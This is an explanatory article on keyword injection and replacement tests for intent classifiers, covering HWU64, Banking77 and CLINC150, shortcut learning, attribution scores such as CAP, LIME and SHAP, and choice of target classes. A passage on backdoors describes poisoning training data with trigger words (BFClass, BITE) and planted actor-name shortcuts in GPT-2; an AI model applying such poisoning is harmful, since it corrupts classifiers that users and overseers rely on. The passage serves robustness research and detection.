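# Keyword injection and replacement as tests of whether text classifiers rely on spurious words

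## What do keyword injection and replacement test?

Keyword injection and keyword replacement are two tests for text classifiers, programs that sort text into a fixed set of classes. In keyword injection, a tester adds to a sentence one or more words typical of a different class. In keyword replacement, the tester replaces words typical of the sentence's own class with words typical of a different one. The tester then runs the classifier on the edited sentence and checks whether the prediction has changed to the class the new words came from. If a careful reader would still give the sentence its old label but the classifier no longer does, the prediction was probably based more on individual words than on the sentence's overall meaning.

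### Intent classification and its datasets

Intent classification assigns a short user request to one of a fixed set of purposes, such as set_alarm or query_alarm. A voice assistant or a bank's chatbot has to do this before it can act on the request. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) describes a wrong intent as the first point of failure of any conversational agent. If someone asks for an alarm at seven and the assistant lists existing alarms instead, the new alarm isn't set, even if the rest of the system works well.

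Three public collections of labelled requests come up again and again in this work.

| Dataset | Intents | Requests | Domains | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HWU64 | 64 | 25,716 | 21 | 7 |
| Banking77 | 77 | 13,083 | 1 | 12 |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 22,500 | 10 | 8 |

Liu, Eshghi and colleagues (2019) collected HWU64 by asking crowd workers how they would talk to a home robot about topics such as alarms, cooking and the weather (*Benchmarking Natural Language Understanding Services for building Conversational Agents*). Its intents are uneven in size. In the 11,036-sentence subset that Liu and colleagues used for their experiments, most intents have 194 sentences, but the one for switching on a light has 38.

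CLINC150 is more uniform. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, collected 150 requests for each of 150 intents: 100 for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. They also added 1,200 requests that fit no intent, which the table leaves out. The intents are divided equally among ten domains, and *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) compares the dataset to a single system that handles many different services. Many pairs of intents, such as setting an alarm and paying a bill, therefore have little in common and are easy to tell apart.

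Banking77 is harder in this respect because all 77 intents concern banking and some partly overlap. Casanueva and colleagues point out that individual words do not always determine the intent. In their examples, "Could you assist me in finding my lost card?" belongs to the intent for lost cards, while "I found my lost card. Am I still able to use it?" belongs to the intent for linking an existing card. Both contain "lost card" and a form of "find". Researchers still use CLINC150 and Banking77 as benchmarks. For example, *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) reports results on both.

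The central study of keyword tests on intents, *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025), uses all three datasets. (Its description of HWU64 as having 18 domains and balanced intents does not match Liu and colleagues' own counts.) The study tests RoBERTa-Base, a small language model from the same family as BERT. Such models first learn to predict blanked-out words in a large amount of general text. To fine-tune one into a classifier, the developer adds an output layer that gives each intent a score, then trains the whole model on labelled requests, updating both the old and new parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). The classifier predicts the intent with the highest score.

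Labelled requests cost money, and a company that adds a new service often has only a handful. Researchers simulate this with few-shot experiments. "5-shot" means five labelled training sentences per intent, or 320 sentences for HWU64, 385 for Banking77 and 750 for CLINC150. Accuracy falls with so few examples. Casanueva and colleagues fine-tuned the large version of BERT, with 340 million parameters, and got 93.66% on Banking77 with all the training data and 83.42% with ten sentences per intent. Chance associations between words and intents also become more likely. If "check" occurs in four of the five sentences for query_alarm and in none of the five for set_alarm, the training data contains no evidence against treating "check" as decisive.

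### Why ordinary accuracy can miss a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails when the test conditions change. In their simplest example, a small neural network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the link between shape and position is broken, it does no better than random guessing, because it had learned to use position and hardly used shape.

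At least three rules fit the original pictures: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, which is lower for the moons because they are smaller. People would call shape the intended rule, but the other two fit the pictures just as well.

A bigger test set of the same kind would not have helped. Dataset builders usually shuffle one pool of examples and split it into training and test sets, so both sets share the same regularities, including accidental ones. If two rules give the same output on every example the pool can contain, they will have equal accuracy on any test set drawn from it, whatever its size. Telling the rules apart requires examples from outside the pool on which they disagree.

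Language data have the same problem. In one dataset of arguments, BERT could beat chance just by detecting the word "not". Bihani and Rayz (2024) report in *Learning Shortcuts*, a survey of such cases, that BERT's score fell from three points below the human baseline to chance once researchers removed such cues.

Larson and colleagues put all the sentences by a given crowd worker into the same part of the CLINC150 data, so that a classifier could not benefit from recognising one person's phrasing. This precaution does not stop a classifier from relying on a word that nearly every worker uses for the same intent.

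Larson and colleagues also trained a linear support vector machine on "bags of words", which record the words in a sentence but not their order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" are identical. The classifier adds up a weight for each word and picks the class with the highest total. It scored 91.0% on the dataset's 150 intents, and fine-tuned BERT scored 96.9%. BERT could be using a more sophisticated method, but its high score is poor evidence of one, because a classifier that ignores word order also gets most of the test right. Geirhos and colleagues recommend, as a rule of thumb, not crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result equally well.

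### A word-counting classifier

An invented classifier shows what the keyword tests add. It knows only two intents and three words:

- "alarm" adds 2 points to set_alarm and 2 points to query_alarm;
- "set" adds 1 point to set_alarm;
- "check" adds 1.5 points to query_alarm.

"Set an alarm for seven" scores 3 for set_alarm and 2 for query_alarm, so the classifier correctly predicts set_alarm. "Check my alarm" scores 2 for set_alarm and 3.5 for query_alarm, so it correctly predicts query_alarm. The classifier looks excellent on a test set of sentences like these.

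A tester then injects the word "check" to make "Set an alarm for seven so I can check the oven." The classifier scores set_alarm at 3 and query_alarm at 3.5, so its prediction flips to query_alarm, even though the user still wants the same alarm and has only added a reason.

The original sentence gives set_alarm, the source class, a lead of 1 point over query_alarm, the target class. An injected word flips the prediction if it favors the target class by more than that lead, and here it favors that class by 1.5 points. The word "alarm" has no effect because it counts equally for both classes. If the user had said "set" twice, the lead would have been 2 and the prediction would not have changed, even though the classifier would have relied on keywords just as much. A flip is therefore evidence of reliance on keywords, but the absence of a flip does not rule it out. Neural networks such as RoBERTa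 do not add up fixed weights per word, so this calculation cannot be done for them, but their confident predictions can also hide a reliance on keywords.

Keyword replacement is a harder test than injection because it also removes the words that supported the right answer. In "I need an alarm for seven to check the oven", "set" has been removed and "check" added. The correct label, which led by 1 point before, now trails query_alarm by 2 to 3.5, although a human reader still sees a request for a new alarm. Replacement is also easier to get wrong. Simply swapping "set" for "check" would have produced "Check an alarm for seven", which reads as a question about an existing alarm, so a classifier would be right to switch to query_alarm.

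A good classifier should not ignore "check". *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* opens with the same pair of intents, and in that example "check" is the word the classifier should rely on, because "set" and "alarm" can appear in both kinds of request. How the word is used matters, since checking an alarm is an intent on the list, while checking an oven is something the user plans to do. Researchers call a word spurious when it predicts a class in the data but does not make the text belong to that class.

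Ordinary requests sometimes serve as this kind of test by chance. HWU64 contains the sentence "what alarms i have set", which is a query. If the invented classifier treats "alarms" as "alarm", it gives set_alarm a score of 3 and query_alarm a score of 2, so it gets the sentence wrong. It also has no basis for classifying "wake me up at nine am on friday", a request to set an alarm that contains none of its three words. An ordinary test set therefore catches some word-counting, but how much depends on how often people happen to phrase things awkwardly. A keyword test removes that dependence by producing awkward sentences on purpose. In the central study, a large language model, GPT-4o, writes them.

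Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar test in computer vision, called the cue-conflict test. In one example, a picture of a cat is given the texture of elephant skin. People see a cat, but standard networks classify it as an elephant. Keyword injection creates the same sort of conflict in text by adding a word associated with one class to a request that belongs to another. Geirhos and colleagues also say that any test of generalization beyond the training data should use clearly different data, have a well-defined correct answer, and be hard for most current models. The second condition needs the most care in keyword tests, because changing a word can make the correct answer unclear, as in "Check an alarm for seven."

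Research on reading comprehension used a version of injection years earlier, inserting whole sentences instead of words. In *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022) trace it to 2017, when Jia and Liang added distractor sentences to the passages that models had to answer questions about. The models failed on the modified passages. Ho and colleagues define adversarial examples as ones that mislead models but not humans, and they distinguish edits that preserve the correct answer from edits that change it. Injection is meant to preserve the correct answer.

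### Synonym attacks and backdoors

Two other techniques also change words in order to change predictions, and it is easy to confuse them with keyword tests.

A synonym attack replaces words with others as close as possible in meaning. The best-known is TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019). TextFooler deletes each word of a sentence in turn to find which ones the model's score depends on most. Starting with the most important word, it tries up to 50 near-synonyms with the same part of speech, discards any that change the sentence too much by an automatic similarity measure, and continues until the prediction flips. On one set of movie reviews, it cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about one word in six.

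The invented classifier is also vulnerable to this attack. "Program an alarm for seven" earns no point for "program", so the two intents tie at 2. Here the classifier ignores a word that should count towards set_alarm, whereas in the oven sentence it counts a word towards query_alarm that should not count at all. Fixing one fault could leave the other in place. The methods also differ in practice. TextFooler has to query the model it is attacking, but a tester can write a set of keyword-edited sentences once and run every model on it.

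Backdoors differ in that an attacker creates the link between word and class. In the basic method, described in *BFClass* (2021), the attacker inserts a trigger into a small part of the training set and changes the labels of those texts to the target class. A model trained on this data learns to predict the target class when the trigger appears. Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022) show in *BITE* that the attacker doesn't need to change any labels. They altered 1% of the training data, adding ordinary words such as "just", "really" and "film" to texts that already belonged to the target class, so that these words became much more typical of that class than they naturally are. The backdoored model is supposed to behave normally on clean text and to output the target class when enough of the trigger words appear.

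Unlike backdoor attacks, keyword tests do not change the training data. They are meant to find links between words and classes that already exist because of how people talk or how the dataset builders collected their sentences. At test time, though, the two procedures are much the same, since both involve putting words into sentences and measuring how often the classifier predicts the target class. *BFClass* reports that this rate is typically more than 90% for a successful backdoor. A keyword test could therefore find a planted trigger by chance, and one could not tell from the flipped predictions alone whether an attacker or an accident of data collection had created the link.

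## How are the keywords of a class found?

In the alarm example, the tester knew that "check" was typical of query_alarm. With 77 or 150 intents, a program has to make the keyword lists. It can count words in each class's training sentences, which requires no model, or run a model and measure how much each word contributes to the predictions. The two approaches often pick different words, because a word can be typical of a class even if a classifier relies on it very little.

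### Corpus statistics

TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) gives a word a high score if it is frequent in one document and absent from most others. Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *MASKER*, apply it to classes by joining all the training texts of a class into one long document. A word's score in a class is tf × idf, where

- tf = 0.5 + 0.5 × (the word's count in the class ÷ the count of the class's most frequent word)
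- idf = log(number of classes ÷ number of classes in which the word occurs)

The word's final score is its highest score in any class.

With 150 classes, a word that occurs in every class has an idf of 0, and a word that occurs in only one has an idf of about 5.01. (All logarithms here are natural.) Rare words can score high because tf never falls below 0.5. Suppose a misspelling occurs once in the whole dataset, in a class whose most frequent word occurs 100 times. It scores 0.505 × 5.01, or 2.53. If "alarm" is the most frequent word in its own class but also occurs in 12 others, it scores log(150/13), or 2.45, and ranks below the misspelling.

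Pointwise mutual information (PMI) has a similar weakness. It compares the share of a class among sentences containing the word with the share of that class overall:

PMI = log(p(class | word) ÷ p(class))

A word that occurs in 100 training sentences, 60 of them in one of 150 equally large classes, has a PMI of log(0.6 × 150), or 4.5, for that class. A word that occurs only once has a PMI of log 150, or 5.0, for the class where it appears, so it ranks higher despite much less evidence. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) note in *Competency Problems* that researchers have dealt with this by setting arbitrary cutoffs for rare words.

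Local mutual information multiplies pointwise mutual information (PMI) by the share of all sentences that both contain the word and belong to the class. In CLINC150, which has 15,000 training sentences, a word with a PMI of 4.5 that appears in 60 of the class's sentences would score 60/15,000 × 4.5 = 0.018, while a word that appears only once would score 0.0003.

Gardner and colleagues use a significance test instead. Their z-statistic is

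z = (p̂ − p₀) ÷ √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences in the class, and p₀ is the share to expect if word and class were unrelated. For the word above, p̂ is 0.6, p₀ is 1/150 and n is 100. The numerator is 0.593 and the denominator 0.0081, so z is about 73. A word with 6 of its 10 occurrences in the class has the same PMI, but its z is only 23.

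These z-scores shouldn't be converted into probabilities. A word that occurs only once gets a z of 12, normally overwhelming evidence, even though it had to fall into some class. The test relies on an approximation that holds only for large n, as Gardner and colleagues say in a footnote. With 150 classes, even 100 occurrences are few, since chance would put fewer than one of them in a given class on average. An exact binomial calculation would be safer, especially with five training sentences per intent.

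Gardner and colleagues' main dataset, SNLI, has only three classes. In each pair of sentences, the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). They found far more words linked to a label than a PMI ranking would suggest, including "for" and "to" for neutral pairs and "there" and "near" for entailment. Each of these words appears only slightly more often with one label than with the others, but the words are so common that the difference is statistically clear.

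They tested whether models learn these links by giving a trained classifier single words as input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The classifier's average probability for the label was higher for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, a similar but much smaller dataset, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points. A high z is therefore some evidence of what a model learns, although single words are unlike the model's usual inputs.

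A cruder check measures how well the most common words together predict the label. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Tian and colleagues (2024) trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on each of a range of misinformation datasets, using only the dataset's 40 most frequent words, excluding function words such as "the". They flagged 12 datasets because these words predicted the labels suspiciously well. In one of them, nearly all tweets that mention politicians are labelled "false". This check is useful for spotting a suspect dataset, but it doesn't show which words a more capable model would use.

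### Scores from a trained model

An attribution score measures how much one word contributed to a model's prediction. The scores that take the least computation come from attention. BERT and similar models build a vector that represents the whole text, and attention weights control how much each word feeds into it. Moon and colleagues train a classifier in the usual way, then scale the attention weights within each training text and average them over repeated uses of a word. They add up the results for each word over all the training texts.

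Moon and colleagues compared this method with TF-IDF on reviews from 50 Amazon product categories. TF-IDF's top ten keywords included "305" and "forerunner", while the attention keywords included words such as "watch" and "chips". They call the TF-IDF keywords uninformative, and their training method also worked better with the attention keywords. "305" and "forerunner" probably both come from the Garmin Forerunner 305, a running watch. If so, they identify the product category but occur in too few reviews to affect many predictions. The attention formula is also limited for keyword tests because it sums over all classes and produces one common list, so the tester still has to work out which class each word supports.

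Gradient methods measure how much the score of a class would change if a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model, changed slightly. The result, called the gradient, is also a list of numbers, and researchers reduce it to a single number in different ways. "Gradient L2" takes the length of the gradient vector. "Gradient × Input" multiplies the gradient by the embedding, number by number, and adds up the results. This sum can be negative, so a word can count against a class.

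A plain gradient can miss a decisive word if the model is already certain. Imagine that a class score rises from 0 to 1 as a word goes from absent to half present, and then stays at 1. With the word fully present, the gradient is 0, although the word accounts for the whole score. Integrated gradients solve this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as a blank input, to the real input:

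score of a word = (embedding − baseline) · average gradient along the line

In the example, the gradient is 2 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 1 and the word gets a score of 1. The scores of all the words add up to the difference between the model's output for the sentence and its output for the baseline.

LIME scores words using only the model's inputs and outputs. It makes many copies of the sentence with random words hidden, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which words are visible. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. Each word's score is its coefficient in the formula.

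SHAP scores each word by its Shapley value, an idea from game theory. This is the average change in the model's output from adding the word to those already visible, over all possible orders of adding the words. Suppose a model gives set_alarm a probability of 0.1 with no words visible, 0.3 with "set", 0.5 with "alarm" and 0.9 with both. Adding "set" first raises the probability by 0.2, and adding it after "alarm" raises it by 0.4, so its score is 0.3. Likewise, "alarm" gets 0.5. With many words there are too many orders to try, so programs estimate the average.

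None of these scores shows whether a classifier should rely on a word. *DBR* (2025), a method for making classifiers less dependent on shortcuts, treats the words with the highest integrated-gradients scores in a text as shortcuts. By that rule, "check" in "Check my alarm" could easily count as a shortcut, even though a classifier should rely on it there.

### The CAP score

A large language model can also help find keywords. *UNMASK* (2026) prompts one to propose word patterns that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a particular word. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* instead measures how a language model's predictions change when words are removed, and calls the resulting score the Class-Aware Attribution Prior (CAP). The paper developed CAP mainly as a training signal for small classifiers, but also uses it to choose the keywords for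 its injection and replacement tests.

The calculation for one training sentence has four steps:

1. Make n = 100 copies of the sentence with randomly chosen words masked. The number of masked words ranges from two to just over half the sentence, and there are also copies with only one word masked.
2. Give each copy to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, together with the task instructions and the full list of classes. Record the probability p that the model assigns to the correct label.
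3. Convert each probability into z = −1/log p. (This z has nothing to do with the z-statistic.)
4. Use ridge regression to find one score per word, so that the scores of the visible words in each copy add up as nearly as possible to its z.

Ridge regression is ordinary least squares with a penalty on large scores. If mᵢ is a list of ones and zeros for the visible and masked words in copy i, the word scores α minimize

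Σ(zᵢ − α·mᵢ)² + λ‖α‖²

with λ = 0.1. The formula has a single exact solution, which a computer can find very quickly.

CAP differs from the paper's use of LIME and SHAP on the same language model mainly in its class list. LIME and SHAP gave similar scores on Banking77 (a correlation of 0.8), and both favored words closely associated with the correct label. CAP is meant to favor words that distinguish the label from neighboring ones.

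The third step has a large effect on the scores:

| Probability p | −1/log p |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99.5 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 |
| 0.01 | 0.22 |

The paper takes logarithms because labels of several tokens (the pieces of words that a language model processes) can have extremely small probabilities. But this transform does little to spread small probabilities apart. It mostly stretches differences near 1, so the copies for which the language model assigns a probability near 1 dominate the regression.

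Take "check my alarm", with query_alarm as the correct label and set_alarm as the only other class. There are six ways to mask one or two of the three words. With invented probabilities, they give:

| Visible words | p | z |
|---|---|---|
| check | 0.8 | 4.48 |
| my | 0.5 | 1.44 |
| alarm | 0.4 | 1.09 |
| check, my | 0.8 | 4.48 |
| check, alarm | 0.9 | 9.49 |
| my, alarm | 0.5 | 1.44 |

If each copy enters the regression once, "check" scores 5.25, "alarm" 2.19 and "my" −0.03. The highest score goes to "check", the word that distinguishes the two intents, which is roughly what CAP is meant to achieve.

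The score for "alarm" is odd, though, because the word by itself gives query_alarm a probability slightly below 50%. The same regression on the raw probabilities gives 0.62 for "check" and 0.29 for both "alarm" and "my". The transform puts "alarm" ahead of "my" mainly because it turns an increase from 0.8 to 0.9 into one from 4.48 to 9.49. "My" gets 0.29 because the regression has no constant term to absorb the 50% probability that a meaningless input would get with two classes, so that probability is divided among the words. With 77 or 150 classes, this starting probability is usually much smaller.

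Scores also depend on which classes are on the list. If the list included an intent for checking email, "check my" would fit two classes, so the probability of query_alarm would fall and "check" would score lower.

The estimated word scores also vary more with the random draw of masks when a request is longer. A seven-word request, the average in HWU64, has 98 possible masks under the paper's rule, so 100 random copies cover a good share of them. A 12-word request, the average in Banking77, has 3,301 possible masks, so 100 copies cover only a small share, although the regression can still estimate 12 scores without using every mask.

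### From word scores to a class list

The paper builds a keyword list for each class by combining each word's scores across the class's training sentences. It does not give the rule for combining them, the length of the lists, or how it treats function words and variants such as "alarm" and "alarms". It also does not specify the base of the logarithm, but changing the base would multiply every score by the same number and leave the ranking unchanged.

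How the scores are combined matters much more. Suppose "alarm" occurs in 90 sentences of a class with an average score of 2, and "bedside" occurs in one sentence with a score of 9. Averaging ranks "bedside" first, which brings back the rare-word problem of TF-IDF and PMI. Summing ranks "alarm" first, by 180 to 9, but favors any common word with a small positive score. The transform makes things worse, because one sentence on which the language model is 99% certain can produce scores many times larger than those from other sentences. Scaling the scores within each sentence before combining them would help. The paper does this when it combines CAP with other methods for training, but does not mention it for the keyword lists.

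*Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2024) describes TOKI, a tool that uses an explicit rule to find keywords. For each class, TOKI takes the training texts that the classifier gets right, scores their words with a method such as LIME, and averages each word's scores. It then uses word embeddings to group words with similar meanings. A group counts as keywords if its average embedding is close enough to that of the class name. TOKI sets the threshold at the similarity that best separates about 32,000 pairs of synonyms from 32,000 random pairs. Several embedding methods vote on each word, since any one of them may have biases.

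TOKI's keywords are words that a classifier *should* use, so the tool deliberately leaves out some of the words that keyword injection is meant to find. In one example, a classifier labeled an Amazon review negative largely because of "back", "the", "anything" and "through". Tung and colleagues then inserted "back", "through" and "anything" into a positive review without changing its meaning, and the prediction flipped to negative. A list filtered to words related to "negative" would have missed all three. For an injection test, it would be better to keep TOKI's averaging step and skip the filter.

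### Do the scores find the words a model really uses?

Attribution methods often disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which Gradient L2 scores "eastwood" highest of all the words in a film review and Gradient × Input scores it lowest, for the same prediction by the same model. Asking people to mark the important words wouldn't settle which method is right, because the model may not use the words that people would. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that planting a known shortcut provides a ground truth about the model, which human annotations cannot do.

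Bastings and colleagues did this with made-up tokens. In the simplest version, the presence of one token determined the label. In the second, a token determined the label only if another special token was also in the text. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label. Filippova and Ebert (2022), two members of the team, give an example in their summary of the work: "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets the negative label because "zeroa" comes before "onea". The team added the modified texts to the ordinary training data, enlarging it by 20%.

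The team then confirmed that the models had learned the rules. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, every model trained with the planted tokens scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The tokens must therefore have driven the predictions, and a good attribution method should rank them at the top. For BERT on short film reviews, these were the shares of planted tokens that reached the top one or two places:

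| Method | One token | Token needing a second | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient L2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 masked copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |

The simplest method, Gradient L2, did best only on BERT. On an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, it found 0.51 of the ordered pairs, while Gradient × Input found 0.92. For BERT, averaging the numbers in the gradient instead of taking its length lowered the result for a single token from 0.99 to about 0.4. These differences are large, but smaller ones between methods may be noise because Bastings and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

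CAP was not among the methods tested, and *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* reports no planted-token test. The most similar method in the table is LIME, which also hides random words and fits a linear formula. With only 100 masked copies, the number CAP uses, LIME found 89% of the single tokens in these film reviews and 71% of the ordered pairs. Requests to an assistant are shorter than film reviews, which should make their keywords easier to find. CAP probably finds most single words that have a strong effect and is less reliable when words matter only in combination.

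Made-up tokens that always determine the label are an extreme case, however. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names, which are closer to ordinary keywords. They inserted one name into positive film reviews and another into negative ones, in only 0.3% of the training set, and trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify the reviews. Swapping in the "negative" actor's name cut accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%. When each name occurred in 0.1% of the training reviews and matched its label only 80% of the time, the wrong name still lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points.

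Eshuijs and colleagues then checked whether attribution scores separated the planted names from random ones. LIME did better than integrated gradients, in line with the Google results for BERT. Their own method finds the parts of the network that push the output towards a label and traces them back to individual words. It separated the names about as well as LIME by one measure and better by another, and it needed only one run of the model per text, compared with 3,000 for LIME. They tested it on only one kind of shortcut, so it may not work as well for intent keywords.

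In *idSCD*, Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026) score each word by how closely the direction of its embedding in the trained model matches that of the classifier's weights for a class, minus the lowest such value for any class. To check these scores, they trained models on several datasets together and then again with one dataset left out. The resulting change in the scores always resembled the scores of a model trained only on the missing dataset more than those of models trained on the others. This is good evidence that the scores reflect what a model learned from particular data, but it doesn't show that any given word affects a prediction, which is what matters for a keyword test.

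Another problem with using CAP to test RoBERTa is that the scores come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which may rely on different words. RoBERTa could therefore pass the test because the list left out the words it depends on. A tester could reduce this risk by adding words that score highly on RoBERTa itself, for example with Gradient L2. If a prediction does flip, the result still shows that the injected word changed RoBERTa's output, regardless of how the word was chosen.

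## How does keyword overlap pick hard target classes?

A tester with a keyword list for every class still has to choose which class to take the injected words from. In CLINC150, each source class has 149 possible target classes, and some make the test much harder than others.

Suppose the invented alarm classifier has a third intent, play_music, and "play" adds 2 points to it. "Set an alarm for seven so I can play tennis" then scores 3 for set_alarm and 2 for play_music, so the prediction stays correct. Adding "check the oven", by contrast, changed the prediction to query_alarm.

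When two classes share keywords, the source sentence usually already contains some of them, which gives the target class a head start. "Play" is a stronger keyword than "check", but it fails because play_music started 3 points behind, while query_alarm started only 1 point behind.

A word from a distant class can also look out of place. It is hard to add "overdraft" to an alarm request without making the request strange, and if the classifier then mislabels the request, the strangeness may be the reason.

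### Measuring overlap

The simplest measure is plain Jaccard similarity, the number of keywords two classes share divided by the number of different keywords they have between them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Weighted Jaccard similarity also takes into account how important each word is to each class. For every word, it compares the smaller of the two weights with the larger, counting a missing word as 0:

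J_w(A, B) = Σ min(a, b) ÷ Σ max(a, b)

Here are three invented keyword lists, with weights that add up to 1 in each class:

- set_alarm: alarm 0.5, set 0.3, wake 0.2
- query_alarm: alarm 0.5, check 0.3, time 0.2
- play_music: play 0.5, song 0.3, music 0.2

| Pair | Plain Jaccard | Weighted Jaccard |
|---|---|---|
| set_alarm and query_alarm | 1/5 = 0.20 | 0.5/1.5 = 0.33 |
| set_alarm and play_music | 0/6 = 0 | 0/2 = 0 |

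If "alarm" had a weight of 0.9 in both alarm intents, and each intent's other words shared the remaining 0.1, weighted Jaccard would rise to 0.82 while plain Jaccard would stay at 0.20. The weighted version therefore better detects when two classes depend mostly on the same word.

Both versions depend on how the tester prepares the lists. Adding "my", "me" and "please" to all three lists would raise the plain overlap between the alarm intents to 0.50, but it would also give the unrelated intents set_alarm and play_music an overlap of 0.33. If one list has "alarm" and the other has "alarms", a program that matches exact spellings does not count them as a shared keyword.

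Jaccard similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't show whether one class's keywords occur more often in another class's texts than the reverse, which matters for injection. Moon and colleagues instead measure how often the keywords of one class occur in the texts of another. In HWU64, people use "set" when they ask about alarms, as in "what alarms i have set", but they probably use "check" less often when they want a new one. Training requests like this one are evidence that "set" isn't decisive, so adding "set" to a query should be an easier test than adding "check" to a request for a new alarm.

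### Do classifiers confuse classes that share keywords?

*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* compared the classes in Banking77 by the words with the highest LIME scores in each. Many classes had distinctive keywords, but some shared many keywords.

The paper then trained a classifier normally, took the 15 classes with the most errors, and plotted the errors against the keyword overlap between classes. Most errors were between classes with high overlap. But the plot leaves out the other 62 classes, and the paper does not report what share of all class pairs have high overlap. High overlap would be a very good predictor of confusion if 5% of pairs had it and accounted for 60% of the errors, but hardly a predictor at all if half of the pairs had it. The paper describes substantial overlap as limited to a subset of classes, so the first case is probably closer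 to the truth.

Errors in other text tasks follow a similar pattern. *DRAGON* (2026), a classifier for software repositories, often labels web applications as websites or servers. In *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* (2026), the tweets that a model wrongly flags as propaganda share vocabulary with real propaganda that attacks people or shifts blame.

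There is also evidence at the level of whole datasets. Collins, Rozanov and Zhang (2018), in *Evolutionary Data Measures*, trained 12 kinds of classifier on 78 datasets and searched for simple statistics that would predict the scores. One was the average Jaccard similarity between the ten most frequent words or phrases of each class. Another was Hellinger similarity, which compares the full word frequencies p and q of two classes:

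1 − √(1 − Σ √(p × q))

(With the weights above, it gives 0.29 for the two alarm intents and 0 for set_alarm and play_music.) The best combinations of statistics that Collins and colleagues found had a correlation of about −0.88 with the classifiers' scores. Without any measure of similarity between classes, the best correlation was −0.73, so word overlap seems to help predict difficulty. But their combined measure is unreliable for datasets with more than about 25 equally large classes, because the number of classes then dominates it. It therefore can't rank the three intent datasets.

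None of this shows that shared words cause the errors, because two classes with similar meanings will share words and also be hard to tell apart for other reasons. Collins and colleagues examined 100 film reviews that a model had misclassified, from a dataset whose positive and negative reviews use unusually similar words. They judged that 48 contained both strong praise and strong criticism and would be difficult for a person too. Another 22 were sarcastic, 8 had the wrong label, and a person could easily have classified the remaining 22.

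*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* compares the intent datasets by averaging the sentence embeddings of each class and mapping the similarity between every pair of classes. HWU64 and Banking77 have clusters of very similar classes, while the classes of CLINC150 are more evenly spread and better separated. This fits the number of domains that CLINC150 and Banking77 cover. The comparison is visual and sets no cutoff for "similar", so it doesn't show how many close neighbors a typical class has.

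### How the central study chose its targets

*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* describes target selection briefly. It uses its CAP keyword lists to quantify the difficulty of each pair of classes by "the overlap of keyword distributions". It then says that it "randomly sample[s]" a fixed number of target classes for each source class, with more targets for datasets that have more classes.

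| Dataset | Targets per source class | Pairs used | Possible pairs | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HWU64 | 1 | 64 | 4,032 | 1.6% |
| Banking77 | 2 | 154 | 5,852 | 2.6% |
| CLINC150 | 3 | 450 | 22,350 | 2.0% |

(The possible pairs count each direction separately, because injecting "check" into set_alarm is a different test from injecting "set" into query_alarm.)

The paper doesn't give a formula or threshold for overlap, or explain how the overlap scores were used in the random draw. The word "distributions" suggests weighted keyword lists, possibly compared by weighted Jaccard or Hellinger similarity, but this is a guess. The draw may have included only classes with high overlap, or made those classes more likely to be chosen. It may also have given every other class the same chance, in which case overlap had no influence on the choice.

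These possibilities lead to very different tests. CLINC150 has 15 intents in each domain, so if every other class were equally likely to be chosen, a target would come from the source's own domain only 14 times in 149, or 9% of the time. About three-quarters of source classes would have no target from their own domain even after three draws. The test would then mostly measure what happens when, for example, banking words appear in travel requests. If only high-overlap classes could be chosen, the test would measure how well a classifier separates similar classes, and would reveal little about the effect of unrelated words.

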